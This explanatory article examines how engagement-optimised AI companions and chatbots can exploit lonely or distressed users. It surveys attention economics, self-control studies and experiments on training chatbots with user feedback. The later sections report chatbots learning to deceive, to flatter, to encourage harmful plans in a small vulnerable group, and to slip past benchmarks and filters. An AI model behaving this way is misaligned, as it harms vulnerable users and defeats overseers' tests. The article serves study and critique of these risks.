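# Engagement-optimised design and emotional vulnerability in AI content and companion chatbots

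## What counts as exploiting emotional vulnerability for engagement?

Engagement-optimised design is the practice of adjusting an online service so that people use it more. Engagement is measured in minutes spent, messages sent and days on which a person returns. Social media companies made the practice familiar, and it now matters for AI-generated content and for chatbots that people treat as friends, partners or confidants. Critics object that a product can increase engagement by reaching people when they are lonely, grieving or unable to stop, and that a company that tracks only engagement may not notice or may not care.

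### How attention earns money

In his 1971 essay *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World*, the social scientist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up people's attention, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. This is the founding idea of the "attention economy", a term for the markets that grew up around that scarcity. In many of them, the service is free and the company sells its users' time to advertisers.

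Companies that compete for attention have to measure it. Most track time spent and retention, the share of users who are still using the service after a given time, such as 30 days. Users who leave are called churn. To improve these figures, companies run A/B tests, in which they give different versions of a product to random groups of users and compare what the groups do. If 41% of the people who saw one home screen return the next day, against 40% for the other, the company adopts the first screen.

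Recommender systems, the software that picks what each person sees next, apply the same logic to individuals. In a common design, a model predicts how likely the user is to click on an item, watch it to the end, comment on it or share it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight the company set, adds up the results and shows the items with the highest totals. The total doesn't account for whether the user will be glad afterwards unless someone adds a term for it.

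How much a company gains from extra use depends on its business model. Companies that sell advertising gain most directly, because they can show more advertisements the longer a user stays. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of five AI companion apps, found that HiWaifu, an app for chatting with anime characters, plays a full-screen video advertisement each time a user opens a chat. Subscribers usually pay the same fee for ten messages a month as for a thousand, and the company has to pay for the computing power behind every reply. Heavy use therefore helps a subscription company only if it keeps the customer from cancelling, which makes a user's attachment more valuable to the company than the hours they spend in the app. Companies that sell in-app purchases, such as virtual gifts or coins, benefit from moments when a user wants something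 enough to pay immediately. Linky, another of the five apps, sets its users daily tasks and offers slot-machine games.

Some of these designs are dark patterns, which get users to do what serves the company instead of what they intended. For example, a free trial might take one tap to start and nine to cancel. Rauh and colleagues adopt a definition from Mathur, Kshirsagar and Mayer, under which an interface qualifies if it alters people's choices or information in a way that benefits the designer and harms users' welfare, "regardless of designer intent". This matters for chatbots because much of the argument about them depends on whether anyone meant to do what the product does.

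### Who is vulnerable, and what "targeting" them means

Emotional vulnerability is a passing state or a lasting trait that makes a person easier to influence against their own interest. A widower who cannot sleep in the month after the funeral and answers any message that arrives at 2 a.m. is in a vulnerable state, but the same message may not affect him a year later. A woman who has always expected her friends to drop her, and reads every slow reply as the start of it, has a trait that psychologists call anxious attachment, which stays with her from one app to the next. A system that exploits a state has to get the timing right, perhaps from the hour or wording of a message, while a record of past behaviour may be enough to exploit a trait. Contact with a vulnerable person is not necessarily harmful, and the widower may be better off for having someone, or something, to write to.

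Saying that a product "targets" emotionally vulnerable people can mean that a designer chose to target them. For example, a product manager might notice that users send twice as many messages after a break-up and order a notification for the following evening.

An optimiser can learn to exploit emotional vulnerability without anyone intending it. Suppose one in ten users of a companion app is lonely, and the app tests a notification that reads "I've been thinking about you" against a neutral reminder. The warmer message raises the share of lonely users who return the next day from 40% to 60% and makes no difference to the others. Averaged over all users, that is a gain of 2 percentage points, so the team adopts the message. The whole gain came from lonely users, but the team may never have thought about loneliness, and they won't find out unless someone breaks the results down by group. A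 chatbot trained on its users' reactions could go further and learn to use the warm message only with the people it works on.

Alternatively, a model may merely imitate human writing. Language models learn to continue text that people wrote, including many scenes in which one lover begs the other to stay. When a user asks a model to play a girlfriend and then says good night, it may produce a plea because pleas tend to come next in such scenes. The effect also depends partly on how the user interprets the text. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes anthropomorphic design, the deliberate use of human-like cues such as names, voices and emotional language, from anthropomorphism, which is how people interpret a system. The paper connects the latter to the ELIZA effect, named after an early chatbot whose users read more understanding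 and empathy into it than its mechanism justified. Fluent text makes the effect stronger, and knowing that the other party is a computer may not be enough to prevent it.

Transcripts alone, such as those from audits of how companion apps reply to a user's goodbye, cannot show which of these has happened. Evidence of a deliberate choice is held inside the company, in design documents, the written instructions a developer gives the model, or a marketing segment with a label like "recently single". Testing for learned targeting requires an experiment. Researchers could take the same chatbot before and after engagement training and send both versions the same conversations from simulated users who differ only in how lonely they appear. If clingy replies become more common after training, and the increase is largest for lonely users, the optimiser is the likely cause. If they were just as common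 before training, and contented users receive them as often as lonely ones, imitation is the better explanation.

Outsiders can rarely run that comparison. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, identifies limited access to real interaction data as one of the main obstacles to independent research on how chatbots and companions affect people. The origins also become less distinct over time, because a company that finds an imitated plea in its logs, sees that it improves retention and leaves it in place has chosen to keep it.

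### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

A chatbot that tells a lonely user about a choir that meets on Tuesdays is persuading, because it gives the user a reason they can check and lets them say no. Manipulation bypasses or distorts the user's judgement, for example by making them feel guilty about logging off. Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's situation, and it doesn't require trickery. An app could state its price openly, deliver what it promised and still exploit a grieving customer by charging ten times the usual rate. The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be exploitative even when both sides agree to it and gain from it.

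Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, in *Online Manipulation* (2019), argue that manipulative influence is hidden. This view has trouble with guilt trips, which people often recognise and which work anyway. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) covers guilt trips by arguing that the wrong lies in trying to lead someone's beliefs, desires or emotions astray. But someone has to do the trying, so this account seems to exclude an optimiser that runs unsupervised. Michael Klenk, in a 2022 article on online manipulation, instead treats manipulation as a kind of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants an effect and does not care whether the method helps the other person see their own reasons. On Klenk's view, a company that optimises for return visits and never asks why people return may already be manipulating them.

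The disagreement affects how to read survey evidence. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of US adults in which 22% of large language model users said they had felt manipulated. If manipulation is hidden by definition, this question can only pick up attempts that users noticed, along with some false alarms.

Lawyers tend to ask about knowledge and harm. The European Union's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices treats exploiting a consumer's misfortune as a sign of undue influence if the misfortune is grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement and the trader is aware of it. The rule might well not cover an optimiser that targets grieving users without anyone knowing. The EU's AI Act of 2024 prohibits manipulative techniques whose objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant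 harm. It separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities that stem from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Grief and loneliness are not on that list, though a lawyer could argue that isolation is a social situation.

A test that leaves out intent is more useful for judging evidence. A product exploits emotional vulnerability for engagement when it gets people to use it more because they are vulnerable, and this leaves them worse off. Intent still matters for assigning blame and choosing a remedy, since replacing a manager does not change how a trained model behaves. Evidence that lonely people use an app heavily does not meet the test, because lonely people would also make heavy use of a good telephone helpline.

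### How many people turn to chatbots for emotional support

An AI companion is a chatbot that a company designs, or a user adopts, for an ongoing emotional relationship such as friendship or romance. Replika, one of the best-known companion apps, gives each user a single customisable animated character. Some people also use general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude as companions. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people unintentionally formed emotional relationships with an assistant while using it for work.

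The number of active dedicated companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to counts cited by Rauh and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues report that some companions have tens of millions of active users, a figure that includes everyone who uses the apps, whatever their reason.

For assistants, the best recent figure on adults comes from the United States. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with systems like ChatGPT. A third of them, or about 9% of adults online, consider the chatbot a friend. The 27% is a broad group that includes people who confide in a chatbot, ask it about important life decisions or rehearse a difficult conversation with it, and some who would rather deal with it than with other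 people.

Even the number of people who use chatbots at all is uncertain. Rainie and Anderson found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a Pew Research Center figure of 49% for chatbot use, up from 33% two years earlier. Differences in wording and sampling probably account for much of the gap. They may also help explain an outlier that Rauh and colleagues cite, a June 2025 global survey in which 70.5% of respondents had used AI for emotional support.

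Young people's answers vary just as much with the question. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion, according to Gault's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). The Jed Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 American pupils aged 9 to 17. Its *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026) reports that more than half of those in middle and high school use AI when they feel sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) reports from the same survey that nearly two-thirds of pupils use chatbots for schoolwork and also either as companions or in moments of distress.

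The distress counted in these surveys can be quite ordinary. A 15-year-old in Texas told NPR he was so afraid of failing a chemistry test that he kept asking ChatGPT whether he would be OK. This fits all of these definitions of emotional support, though it is very different from a romance with a chatbot.

Many American children use chatbots before they turn 13, the minimum age for the most popular ones. Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) reports a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, as had more than a third of the 9-year-olds. The question covered any use, including homework, so these figures are only an upper limit on emotional use at those ages.

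Company data produce far smaller numbers because they count something more serious. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, show potentially heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues cite this as evidence that some users have developed, or risk developing, emotional dependence, meaning that they keep relying on a chatbot for comfort even though it harms them or is distressing to stop. Another estimate in the same review assumes about 700 million weekly users, which would make 0.15% roughly a million people a week. The figure is OpenAI's measure of its own product, and it covers an assistant. The share could be higher for companion apps, whose users have sought out a relationship or at least a simulation of one. Yet most of them come for reasons other than distress. In a survey of 404 regular companion users that Bengio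 and colleagues reproduce, the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity about the technology.

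## Why can more engagement leave a user worse off?

When a change to an app makes people stay longer, the company usually concludes that they like the change. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference, because it treats people's choices as proof of what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a company to a party host who sees an empty crisp bowl and refills it. The guest who emptied the bowl may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

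### Two selves and four quantities

Their mathematical model describes a user who goes through a feed one item at a time, with two selves sharing control. The impulsive self reacts to the current item and, if the item appeals, moves straight on to the next. The reflective self thinks ahead. It decides whether to open the app, but after that it decides whether to continue only when an item fails to tempt the impulsive self.

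The model defines the user's welfare entirely from the reflective self's point of view. One could object that impulsive enjoyment should count too, and the results below would be milder if it did.

Four quantities determine what happens:

- v, the value: what an average item is worth to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- q, the span: the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
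- p, the moreishness: the probability that impulse alone carries the user on to the next item.
- W, the outside option: what the user would get from spending the same time on something else, such as sleep or a phone call.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants to be there. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. If q is 0.8, the reflective self has a one-in-five chance of being finished after each item, so the average is five items. Each item brings v but takes time worth W, for a net gain of v − W.

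In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to trigger the impulse to continue. That takes p/(1 − p) further items on average. These items are worth nothing to the reflective self and still cost W each. Adding up the two phases gives:

Expected net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If expected net utility is negative, the reflective self does not open the app and the session length is zero.

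### A worked example

Suppose v = 2, q = 0.8 and W = 1, and the company can change only the moreishness, perhaps by making the next video play automatically.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected session length (items) | Expected net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

In every row of the table, the user wants five items. As the company raises p, sessions double in length while the user's benefit shrinks to nothing. Then the user suddenly quits, just after engagement peaks. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can vary only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net utility of exactly zero.

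Zero means that the user is no better off than if they had never opened the app. They would be better off with a less moreish version, but that is a weaker claim than saying the app has damaged their life.

Some moreishness can be good for users, because tempting items are often better items. If v = 2 + p in the example, net utility rises from 5 to about 6.5 as p increases to 0.55. It then falls, because the additional unwanted items outweigh the gain in quality. Sessions are longest, at about 14.5 items, when p = 0.9, where net utility is again zero.

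### Users with little else to do

Emotional vulnerability can enter this model through W. For example, a widower awake at 2 a.m. has fewer good alternatives to his phone than someone with friends in the next room. The following illustration uses the formulas but is not a result of the paper.

For a less busy user, with W halved to 0.5 and everything else unchanged, the five items he wants bring a net benefit of 7.5. Each unwanted item reduces that benefit by 0.5, so he will tolerate 15 of them before the app stops being worth opening. The engagement-maximising session doubles from 10 items to 20, at p = 15/16, and his net benefit is again zero. The busier user would have quit at a much lower p. The less busy user also loses more from the company's optimisation, because a version with no moreishness would have given him a net benefit of 7.5, compared with 5 for the busier user.

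Now suppose the company has 100 users, 60 of whom have little else to do, and must show everyone the same feed. At p = 5/6, all 100 stay and view 1,000 items between them. At p = 15/16, the 40 busier users leave, but the other 60 view 1,200 items. A company that maximised total use would choose the second feed. If it could set p separately for each person, all 100 would stay and view 1,600 items.

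Many people have a poor outside option (a low W) for a few minutes at a time. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study on predicting regretted social media sessions, notes that people often decide whether to scroll when the alternatives seem poor, such as while waiting for a bus. It also cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals. The outside option may therefore be worth more than it seems when someone picks up the phone.

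### Why session data cannot tell the difference

For the original user, with W = 1 and no moreishness, suppose an A/B test shows that a new feed lengthens the average session from five items to six. The feed may have a longer span, with q up from 0.8 to 5/6, in which case net utility has risen from 5 to 6. Or it may be more moreish, with p up from 0 to 0.5, in which case net utility has fallen from 5 to 4. The company can't tell which happened from session length, because the average is six items in both cases, and a larger test would only measure that average more precisely.

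Kleinberg and colleagues get this result even though they assume a platform whose only aim is to make its users happy, and which has to infer their happiness from their behaviour. An altruistic outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed would make the same mistake if the plug-in relied on the same data. Sessions can also lengthen without any impulsive use, when people need more items to get what they came for. A long series of instructional videos may hold viewers longer than one short video that answers their question.

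A company needs other evidence to tell these cases apart. It can survey users about how they feel after long sessions, or check whether fewer people come back while those who do stay longer. It can also insert a pause, after which people who were watching only on impulse will tend to leave and those who still want to watch will carry on.

Willingness to pay also suggests that users don't value all the extra time they spend in a more engaging app. Timko and Adena (2026), in *The impact of behavioral design and users’ choice on smartphone app usage*, ran a field experiment with a news app they had built. According to *The Cost of Captured Attention*, a summary of the study, one version was plain, another had game elements, personalised algorithms and tailored notifications, and a third let users adjust those features or turn them off. The engaging features doubled the time people spent in the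 app. When people could control the features, they used the app less and would pay more for it, although some of them may have been paying for the feeling of control.

### How much use do people not want?

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) is the best-known attempt to measure whether people use social media more than they want to. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set daily time limits, most of which they could not immediately override. The limits were optional, but 78% of the group set ones that constrained their use, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which suggests that at least some were not content with their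 own habits.

The economists separately paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. These participants used the apps 56 minutes less a day during the payments, 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less a day in the three weeks after that. The continued reduction suggests that use is partly a habit.

The limits alone could not show how much long-run use stems from poor self-control, because habits build up. Allcott and colleagues therefore fitted an economic model to both results. The model implies that participants would have used the apps 31% less, or 48 minutes less a day, without self-control problems. This estimate depends on modelling assumptions, such as how fast a habit fades, and on a sample of adults who answered Facebook and Instagram advertisements early in the pandemic.

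In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) add that the estimate rises when they reweight the sample to resemble the US population, and that short-video feeds have grown greatly since the experiment. The effect varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. They estimate that this overuse cost about $4.62 per person over three weeks, but they also cite estimates that individual platforms are worth $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year to their American users. Most people in the experiment seem to fit the middle rows of the table, where users get more than they want of something they are still glad to have.

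Bao (2025), in *Just One More Clip*, bases a newer estimate on real purchases of a drama that a US app sells in 80 one-minute episodes. Viewers unlock episodes with tokens, which are cheaper in larger packages, so someone who keeps buying the smallest package presumably keeps expecting to stop soon. Bao infers that paying viewers meant to watch for 28 minutes on average. They watched for 51, or 82% more. The extra 23 minutes made up 45% of their actual viewing, a share that can be compared with the 31% for social media.

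Viewers may also buy small packages out of caution, to find out whether the drama is any good. In a later presentation of the work, Bao (2026) tests this by calculating what viewers would have saved with a larger package. Before episode 40, they would have lost money on average, so buying small made sense. Between episodes 40 and 70, when they knew the drama well, they would have saved money by buying the $9.99 package instead of the $4.99 one. This is good evidence of a self-control problem among people who got that far, but each ten-episode stretch has fewer than 100 observations. The 82% probably also includes some ordinary caution. The data come from people who paid for one very popular drama, and they may be unusually easy to tempt.

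Bao attributes the overuse to temptation that outlasts each item. In the model, temptation inflates the appeal of the next few minutes of viewing, and this window moves forward as the viewer watches. A one-minute episode fits entirely within the window, so the viewer makes every decision to continue under temptation. Most of a two-hour film falls outside it, and the viewer judges that part more soberly. The 2025 paper estimated that temptation reaches 6.6 minutes ahead on average. The current abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Short Videos, Big Self-Control Problems* (2026), gives 11.2 minutes and keeps the 82% figure. Both estimates are far longer than an episode. In the Kleinberg model's terms, cutting content into short pieces makes it more moreish.

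### Do people see their own overuse coming?

In the Kleinberg model, the user's reflective self knows how often impulse will lead to overuse and opens the app only if the visit is still worth it on average, so net utility cannot fall below zero. The social media experiment by Allcott and colleagues gives some support to the assumption that users can foresee their overuse. The control group's predictions of their future use came within about 4%, or six minutes a day, though they were always too low. But the researchers had just reminded participants of their recent use, and it is easier to predict minutes than to predict how one will feel about them.

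Bao assumes the opposite, that viewers do not realise how their preferences will shift. Both assumptions could be true of the same person. She may know that she spends two hours a day on her phone and still believe each evening that the next episode will be the last.

When forecasts fail, users can suffer a net loss. Bao's 2025 paper estimated that the average user gained $0.21 from the drama, although 49% of users lost out. The 2026 version estimates that the average user loses $0.25 while the company earns $5.32 per user. Because the estimate changed sign between versions, it is unclear whether the average user loses, but in both versions the company's profit far exceeds any gain to the user.

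The Kleinberg model also assumes that items do not change the person who sees them, but the payments experiment contradicts this. People's current use raised their use weeks later, and the economists estimate that this habit is the main reason daily overuse is 48 minutes rather than 22. The outside option could also change. If someone stops answering friends because an app fills the evening, W falls and the formula allows a longer session. The assumption that items are independent describes a conversation even less well, because a chatbot trained on user reactions can fit each reply to what the person has just written.

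### Can users teach the algorithm what they want?

A user who regrets watching celebrity gossip could refuse to click on it so that the algorithm learns to show something else. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models the burden this places on the user. In the model, users decide reflectively whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. All users spend longer on tempting items, though some get more out of another kind. The algorithm recommends whatever it expects to produce the most engagement.

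Suppose the rewarding item is worth 10 to the user and the tempting one 8. Skipping the tempting item means giving up 8 now to gain 2 more from each later recommendation. In the hardest case, where enough other users like the tempting content for the algorithm to favour it by default, Shirali finds that skipping benefits the user only if they plan more than 10/(10 − 8) = 5 interactions ahead. If the tempting item were worth 9, they would have to plan more than 10 ahead, so content that is almost as good is the hardest to get rid of. Users who don't plan that far ahead engage fully with the tempting items, and the algorithm keeps recommending those items.

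A small button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even though pressing it takes effort. Someone who wanted the item would have no reason to make that effort, so the user can show disinterest by pressing the button, without giving up tempting items altogether. If the effort of pressing it is set at 1 and tempting items keep the user engaged twice as long as rewarding ones, the required horizon in the example falls from 5 interactions to 3.5.

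Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them and that the algorithm has complete information about their strategies, so steering a real feed may well be harder. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. To steer it, a distressed person would have to turn down comfort now to get better conversations in later weeks.

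## How does training on user reactions teach a chatbot to exploit vulnerable people?

User-feedback training adjusts a chatbot's replies based on how people reacted to its past ones. These reactions can be deliberate, such as a thumbs-up, or incidental, such as sending another message. Companies like both because users supply them for free, while paid annotators are slow and expensive. But when a distressed person accepts immediate comfort, like the therapy user in Shirali's example, their reaction trains the chatbot to keep offering it.

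### Chai's early experiment

Chai Research runs an app where people chat with characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. The company gave an unusually full account of how it made these characters more engaging in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). It started with a version of GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by today's standards, that had been trained further on novels.

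The researchers took 50 million partial conversations from the app, each ending with a reply from the chatbot, and labelled the replies automatically. In the simplest scheme, a reply counted as engaging only if the user answered it. In another, a reply counted as bad if the user pressed a button to get a different one. The researchers then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. When a user sent a message, the chatbot drafted four replies, and the app showed only the one the reward model scored highest.

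In A/B tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70%. To measure retention, the researchers assigned different reward models to separate groups of at least 10,000 new users each and followed them for 30 days. The changes below are relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicts | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
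| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The paper's abstract attributes the 30% gain in retention to the 70% gain in conversation length, but the version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The label that lengthened conversations most improved retention least. One possible reason, based on the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, is that a reply that leaves users wanting more can prolong a session without making the next one more attractive. The experiment shows that selecting replies by user reactions increases use. However, the paper does not report how users felt afterwards or look separately at lonely users, so the experiment does not establish whom the extra use helped or harmed.

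Chai has continued to optimise for engagement. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), its paper on mixing several models in one conversation, measures engagement as the average time spent per visiting user. According to a timeline on the company's website, it began training the chatbot itself in May 2023 to make chat sessions less likely to end, and a new training algorithm raised engagement by 15% in March 2025. That November the company began work on larger models to increase "user revenue and screentime", and it reports that both rose by 25% when it deployed them in December. In a June 2025 press release carried by the television station WFMJ, the company said that its users spent 196% more time in the app than ChatGPT's mobile users did. The timeline gives no figures for users' well-being.

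### Singling out 2% of users

Picking the best of four drafts limits a company to things its chatbot already says fairly often. Training the chatbot on users' reactions can change its behaviour much more. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful replies. They simulated the users because an experiment on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful.

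The researchers began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly in their tests. In each round, the chatbot talked to many simulated users, and another language model rated how satisfied each user would be. The conversations with the highest scores counted as thumbs-up and those with the lowest as thumbs-down. The researchers then trained the chatbot to give more replies like those in the first group and fewer like those in the second, and used the updated version in the next round.

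The researchers tried this in four settings:

- Therapy: the user describes a temptation, such as taking drugs again, and likes replies that support it. The chatbot learned to encourage the user.
- Booking: the user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see the error. The chatbot learned to lie that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and gives better ratings later in the conversation if they try it and enjoy it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
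- Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion was.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In these first experiments every user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value an uncomfortable truth. So the researchers reran the therapy setting with a mixed population. Each conversation opened with background implying either that the user was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, or that they made their own decisions. The first group, a minority, rewarded harmful validation, and the rest rewarded sound advice.

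Even when the minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while it advised the others properly. The same thing happened when the background differed in other ways, without the word "gullible" or anything like it, so the chatbot seems to need only some detail that separates the people who reward validation from those who don't.

This before-and-after comparison can also distinguish learned targeting from imitation of human writing. The model gave the minority acceptable advice before the training and harmful advice after it, although nobody had told it to treat them differently.

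### Why targeting earns the most reward

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 users with harmful plans, 20 give a thumbs-up only if the chatbot endorses their plan, and the other 980 only if it gives sound advice.

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Endorses everyone's plan | 20 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 980 |
| Endorses the plans of the 20 and gives the rest sound advice | 1,000 |

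No other behaviour can beat the one in the last row, because it gives each user the reply they reward. A chatbot that treated everyone alike would do best by giving sound advice, so the harm depends on a chatbot's ability to tell users apart. The same ability makes a chatbot good at personalisation.

Real users do not come with labels, but a rough clue can be enough. Let p be the probability, given what a user has written, that they belong to the minority. Endorsing the plan earns more reward on average when

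p × a > (1 − p) × b

where a is how much more the minority reward endorsement than sound advice, and b is how much more the others reward sound advice than endorsement. If a and b are equal, endorsement pays whenever p is above one half.

Suppose 18 of the 20 mention that they have nobody else to talk to, and so do 10 of the other 980. Anyone who mentions it then has a 64% chance (18 in 28) of belonging to the minority. If the chatbot endorses the plans of those 28 people and advises the rest soundly, it earns 18 + 970 = 988 thumbs-up, eight more than if it had advised everyone soundly. Ten people who wanted honest advice now get harmful advice because they sound lonely. Approval rises from 98% to 98.8%, which would look like a modest improvement on a company's dashboard.

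### Why tests and safeguards missed it

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models with standard public tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or good advice. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained on a population in which every user rewarded bad behaviour. The therapy model trained on a population in which only 2% of users did so scored the same as the original model. The test questions lacked the clues that triggered the harmful replies, so the chatbot answered them as it would have answered the other 98% of users.

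Averages can hide sycophancy in deployed chatbots too. Anthropic found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of its chatbot Claude's conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to 2026 figures quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. These rates were unusually high among the topics on which people sought personal guidance, so a test made up mostly of other topics would have understated them. The differences between topics don't show that Claude singles out vulnerable people.

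The researchers also tried two safeguards. First, they mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. A plausible explanation is that the models learned good general behaviour from the safety examples, while users' ratings continued to reward harmful behaviour in the therapy setting.

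Second, they had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training conversations and discard the harmful ones. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler tactic. In the therapy and politics settings, it caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

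Asking the chatbot to explain its replies did not solve the problem either. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, but a reviewer who trusted it would have concluded that the model was trying to help.

### How far the result applies to real users

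These experiments show that training can teach a chatbot to identify and exploit a small group of users if those users reward harmful replies and can be told apart from others. They do not show how many such people exist, because the researchers built this group into the simulation. The conversations lasted one or two turns, whereas a companion app may have months of messages to infer a user's state from. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable. They found similar harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so the behaviour is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model, though today's leading models are far more capable.

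The closest published evidence from real users comes from Meta. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model to earn "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that Meta AI users can attach to a reply. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later.

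The model trained on this prediction alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, a small weight on hearts increased them by 9.7%, and three times that weight increased them by 28%. The chatbot's tone became bubblier, while its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers gave hearts too much weight, the chatbot began to end its messages with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often give a heart as they leave.

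Two details of the study resemble the therapy experiment. Hearts were concentrated in a few kinds of conversation, including those in which people bonded with the AI. The reward model also sometimes gave low scores to replies that rightly refused a request, since users seldom give hearts to refusals. Both would push a chatbot towards warmth and compliance with people who want a relationship from it. But the published gains are averages, so they do not show whether the chatbot learned to treat lonely or distressed users differently.

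A later Meta project treated user reactions more cautiously, relying mainly on paid annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased use in week-long A/B tests, by as much as 19.4% among people who used the characters.

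The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up, but judged them unsafe to optimise directly. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a chatbot trained to earn them would learn to flatter. The team used the predictions only to help choose training examples. On user traffic, the reward model scored the chatbot's twelfth version higher than the previous one in 70.7% of comparisons, but use of the twelfth version fell by 2.9% among active users. The team now aims to keep that share of comparisons below 65%.

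That limit protects Meta against a chatbot that scores well on the reward model but that users don't like. A user who likes the chatbot, returns every night and is worse off for it would still be unprotected, because the project's measures would count that user as a success.

Outside researchers have to work with transcripts. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) analyses real conversations between vulnerable users and GPT-4.1, Character.AI and Replika using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain observed behaviour. This method can reveal the goals a chatbot appears to pursue, but not whether training on user feedback is the cause.

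### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of user-feedback training in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users complained immediately, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release.

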